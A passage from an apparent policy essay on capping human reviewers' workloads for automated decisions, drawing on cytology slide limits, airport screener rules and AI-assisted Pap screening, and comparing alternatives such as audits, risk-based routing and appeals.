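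Employers may also fail to notice that reviewers need more time. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are the ones reviewers catch. If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and hurried reviewers correct 330 of those refusals, the manager sees the 330 corrections but few of the 670 remaining errors, so she may conclude that review is working.

An organisation has a stronger incentive to give reviewers enough time when it hears about its mistakes. For example, units that screen airline passengers discard most of their software's matches, and police officers who meet the wrong traveller can complain. The case for legal intervention is therefore strongest where errors harm people who don't know they have been wronged.

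Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, proposes relying on liability instead. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that neither a client nor a regulator can tell from a system's output whether its human overseers are capable, and that records of training and assigned staff are poor evidence of this. A provider could show that its overseers are capable by promising to pay when they fail, if courts will enforce a large enough payment. This suits a business buying a professional service, but a refused loan applicant has no contract with the lender in which to demand such a promise.

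### A hundred slides a day

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a federal law on laboratories, led to a numerical cap on human review. According to CAP Today's *Past now present with*, a 1987 Wall Street Journal article on Pap testing eventually led to the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reports that California legislators considered a limit of 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year. By 1990, newspapers were reporting a federal limit of 80 slides a day.

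Federal rules now limit each worker to 100 slides in any 24 hours, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations. The limit applies across all the laboratories where a person works, so someone who reads 60 slides at one may read only 40 at another that day. Reading 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and someone who examines slides for four hours may read at most 50. Laboratories must record how many slides each worker reads and the hours spent reading them.

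Most workers should have a lower limit. A supervisor must set each worker's limit based on her accuracy, which is assessed partly by rechecking 10% of the cases she called negative, and must reassess the limit at least every six months. Inspectors enforce the rule on individual limits, and cited at least two laboratories under it in 2024 and 2025.

The 100-slide cap came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation by Gutierrez (2016), an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It allows 4.8 minutes a slide, including short breaks. A later federal study timed 102 workers, and their median time for a full manual examination was about the same. Gutierrez notes that the cap might have to change if regulators instead used the time within which workers finish three-quarters of the slides. Choosing between the median and this longer time means deciding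 how often reviewers should have to hurry.

The evidence that hurrying does harm is stronger than the evidence that 100 slides is the right limit. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* summarises a study by Elsheikh and colleagues in which workers' average time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides in which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and their false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. At 3.7 minutes a slide, a worker would finish about 130 slides in eight hours, so a cap of 100 would rule out that pace. The study supports having a limit, but it doesn't measure how accuracy changed when CLIA introduced one.

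### Did the cap become a target?

A manager could turn the cap into a quota by expecting everyone to read 100 slides. The regulation forbids this, stating that the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". However, the existence of the ban is not evidence of how many laboratories obey it.

Some professionals wanted more protection. CAP Today reports a recommendation that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day per worker, which would allow almost seven minutes per slide. Gill (2012) told a federal advisory committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that adjusting the numbers alone was not enough.

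New York is moving towards the federal maximum. Its current standard allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for an experienced worker with documented accuracy and the laboratory director's written approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), proposed in August, would raise the general maximum to 100 and remove the exception for experienced workers. The time available for each slide would fall from six minutes to 4.8, and a laboratory that reads 4,000 slides a day could employ 40 workers instead of 50. Directors would still have to set individual limits. The state took comments until 4 September.

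### When a slide counts as half

Software now does part of the search, which has changed the cap more than any vote on the number. The older machines, which the FDA approved in 2003 and 2008, use software to select small areas of the slide. If the worker sees nothing abnormal in those areas, she can call the slide negative without examining the rest.

The FDA counts such a slide as half, a full manual examination as one, and a slide that gets both as one and a half. A worker with 100 machine-assisted slides, 20 of which also need a full examination, has used 70 of her daily limit of 100 slides. If her laboratory counted each of those 20 slides as one, it would record 60. Gutierrez says that laboratories counted inconsistently, and the FDA issued a clarification in 2010.

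A worker who reads only the selected areas can process 200 slides a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. The regulation doesn't specify that rate but requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, so the manufacturer proposes the rate and the FDA reviews it. The same arrangement for credit would let a software company propose how quickly a bank's employees may review the software's refusals.

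Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) describes the newest system, which collects suspicious cells in a gallery. In the company's study of 1,994 slides, workers using the AI detected 81.5% of the cases with severe precancerous changes or cancer, compared with 74.0% by ordinary microscope, but they also raised more false alarms. The 12 workers' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and their speed was almost unrelated to how many abnormal slides they caught.

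Hologic's results are evidence against the idea that more time means better review. The fastest worker caught 92.3% of abnormal slides and correctly cleared 93.8% of normal ones. The slowest caught 98.0% but cleared only 72.6%. However, Hologic compared different people, and a fast worker may simply be more skilled. It did not reduce the time given to the same worker, as promotion in effect did for the patent examiners. The study also didn't reproduce a full day of 200 cases, since the workers weren't on it full time. More than 30% of its slides were abnormal, compared with roughly 10% in Elsheikh's study, so its workers had more reason to stay alert.

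Independent results also support the time saving. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* found that reviews took 70 seconds, compared with 138 on the older imaging system, and that agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. At that speed, 200 cases take less than four hours, so the cap leaves more than half the day free and laboratories have an obvious reason to ask for a higher one. Hologic already advertises the half-slide count on its website, in *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, as a way to increase "workload potential".

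Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones, which software would update from each worker's speed over the previous two to four weeks. The cap would then reflect real differences between workers. But a worker who started rushing would be allowed to read more slides, unless the formula included her accuracy.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

Under EU aviation security rules, an airport screener should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without interruption. The reasoning comes from research on vigilance. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

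An airport can comply by rotating staff between the screen and other tasks, and an inspector can check this from the login times. But the rule doesn't limit the number of bags a screener sees. If a new bag appears every six seconds, that is 200 bags in 20 minutes. A similar rule would help a loan reviewer who loses concentration after an hour of correct refusals, but not one who has 1.8 minutes for a file that needs 12.

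Airports can also measure whether 20 minutes is the right limit. They already insert fictional weapons into the images, so they can compare how many a screener catches at the start and the end of a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using planted errors to test people who approve AI systems' actions while those people are handling their normal load. It also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer that varies with the risk of the cases.

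Credit and welfare files vary more than slides and bags do. One application may have two pages and another 200, so a single daily limit would be too strict for short files and too loose for long ones. A law could instead require each organisation to test how long its own cases take, set a cap from the results and keep the records for inspection. The cytology rule already sets individual limits partly in this way. Such testing seems feasible for errors in a bank's records, but much less so for disputed news, where nobody may know the right answer when the reviewer has to decide.

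### What the extra time costs

If each productive hour of a reviewer's time costs $45, the lender with 20,000 refusals a month spends $27,000 a month on five reviewers, who have 1.8 minutes for each file. A monthly cap of 600 files per reviewer would allow 12 minutes a file and raise the cost of reviewing every refusal to $180,000 a month. The table uses the invented catch rates from earlier and assumes that 5% of the refusals are wrong. It leaves out correct refusals that reviewers reverse by mistake.

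| Minutes per file | Monthly cost | Wrongful refusals corrected | Cost of each additional correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | $27,000 | 330 | |
| 12 | $180,000 | 860 | About $290 |
| 24 | $360,000 | 900 | About $4,500 |

Paying $290 to correct a wrongful refusal looks reasonable if the applicant badly needed the loan. If only 0.5% of refusals were wrong, each correction would cost about $2,900, and the lender would have a much better case against the cap. The harm matters too, so an agency that wrongly stops someone's only income should be willing to pay more to correct an error than a shop that wrongly refuses a store card. Businesses in Colorado complained that the state had published no such analysis of its rules.

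A cap on workloads can also raise prices for the people it is meant to protect. Critics of CLIA said that it would make Pap tests more expensive and keep vulnerable women from having them. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* modelled both the benefit of more accurate tests and the harm from higher prices. It estimated that if laboratories missed 5% of abnormal tests instead of 15%, there would be 66 fewer invasive cancers for every 100,000 women at average risk who had the test. This estimate assumes that the price had no effect on which women came for testing, but those who could no longer afford the test wouldn't benefit from its greater accuracy.

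Strict enforcement can also reduce capacity. When regulators close a cytology laboratory, somebody may have to reread its old slides. In 1994 and 1995, a working group that the CDC, the US public health agency, helped set up discussed how health departments should respond to such closures.

A cap on workloads can also cause delays, because it doesn't oblige anyone to hire more reviewers, and a backlog builds up if nobody does. The law therefore needs to set a deadline as well as a cap, so that the organisation has to recruit people or make fewer automated decisions.

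### Alternatives to a cap

People who reject one of the four premises tend to favour a different remedy.

| Alternative | Who favours it | What they dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published throughput | EU lawmakers, in part, through the DSA's reporting rules | That organisations will give too little time even when outsiders can see the figures |
| Reviewing fewer, riskier cases | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*; Baum and Laux, if the alternative is perfunctory review | That time for every case is worth the cost |
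| Sampled audits | *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*; US cytology regulators, alongside their cap | That the law must specify time, when it could measure errors |
| AI help for reviewers | Hologic, for cervical slides | That adequate review has to take so long |
| Full automation with appeals | The UK Parliament, for most decisions that don't use sensitive data | That protection requires a person to review each decision |

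The least burdensome option is to publish reviewers' throughput. A lender could report how many refusals its employees reviewed, how many hours they spent, and how many decisions they changed. Disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act are too limited to show how long reviews take, since TikTok's figures for removals and staff are consistent with either 30 seconds or 26 minutes per item. Better figures would help journalists and courts, but a borrower who needs money this week is unlikely to choose a lender by its review times. An average could also look adequate when a few reviews were long and hundreds of files went unread.

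Reviewing fewer cases lets the same staff spend longer on each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to software and sending irreversible or unusual ones to people. Baum and Laux argue that real monitoring of a system may be better oversight than a perfunctory look at every decision. But the software's most confident mistakes could then go unreviewed. In Europe, the unreviewed decisions would also be solely automated, so the organisation would need a legal basis for them.

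Sorting by risk doesn't produce a steady workload either. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a system that decides which transactions people must check. On one dataset, the system sent an average of 46% of transactions to reviewers, below an illustrative limit of 50%, but exceeded that limit in about 41% of periods. An organisation that staffs for the average would be short of reviewers almost half the time.

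In a sampled audit, an auditor rechecks some of the confirmed refusals. This measures results, which are what people affected by the decisions care about, and lets the lender use any method and any amount of time that keeps the error rate low. Audits are better than a workload cap when the right answer is clear and the auditor is independent. They are weaker at helping individuals, because an audit of 300 files doesn't correct the mistakes in the other 19,700 unless the auditor can order a wider recheck.

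AI help can reduce the time a proper review takes, as it did for cervical slides and default judgments. Naito objects that another AI system's answers need checking too, and that a steadily growing caseload soon uses up a one-off gain. By Naito's formula, a tool that saves 26% of the time on each case delays a shortage by just over a year if the caseload grows by 30% a year. Naito would rather limit the work that enters the queue. A benefits agency, for example, could let its software issue only as many fraud flags a week as its staff can investigate. Such a limit on Robodebt would have been far more effective than telling officers to work carefully.

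An advantage of full automation with strong appeals is that the organisation doesn't pretend a person considered each refusal. The few reviewers it employs can also take their time. Green accepts decisions made mainly or solely by algorithms where the software is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. But he criticises reliance on later review, because it places the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know that they can object.

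How much that matters depends on who appeals. Suppose 20% of the lender's refused applicants ask for a review because the notices are good and the form is simple. At 20 minutes per request, including the reply, 12 reviewers can handle the 4,000 requests, whereas examining every file properly would require 34. If half of the 1,000 wrongly refused applicants ask for a review and reviewers catch 86% of the errors, they correct 430 refusals, 100 more than five hurried reviewers would correct by skimming every file. If only 100 of the wrongly refused applicants ask, the reviewers correct 86 refusals.
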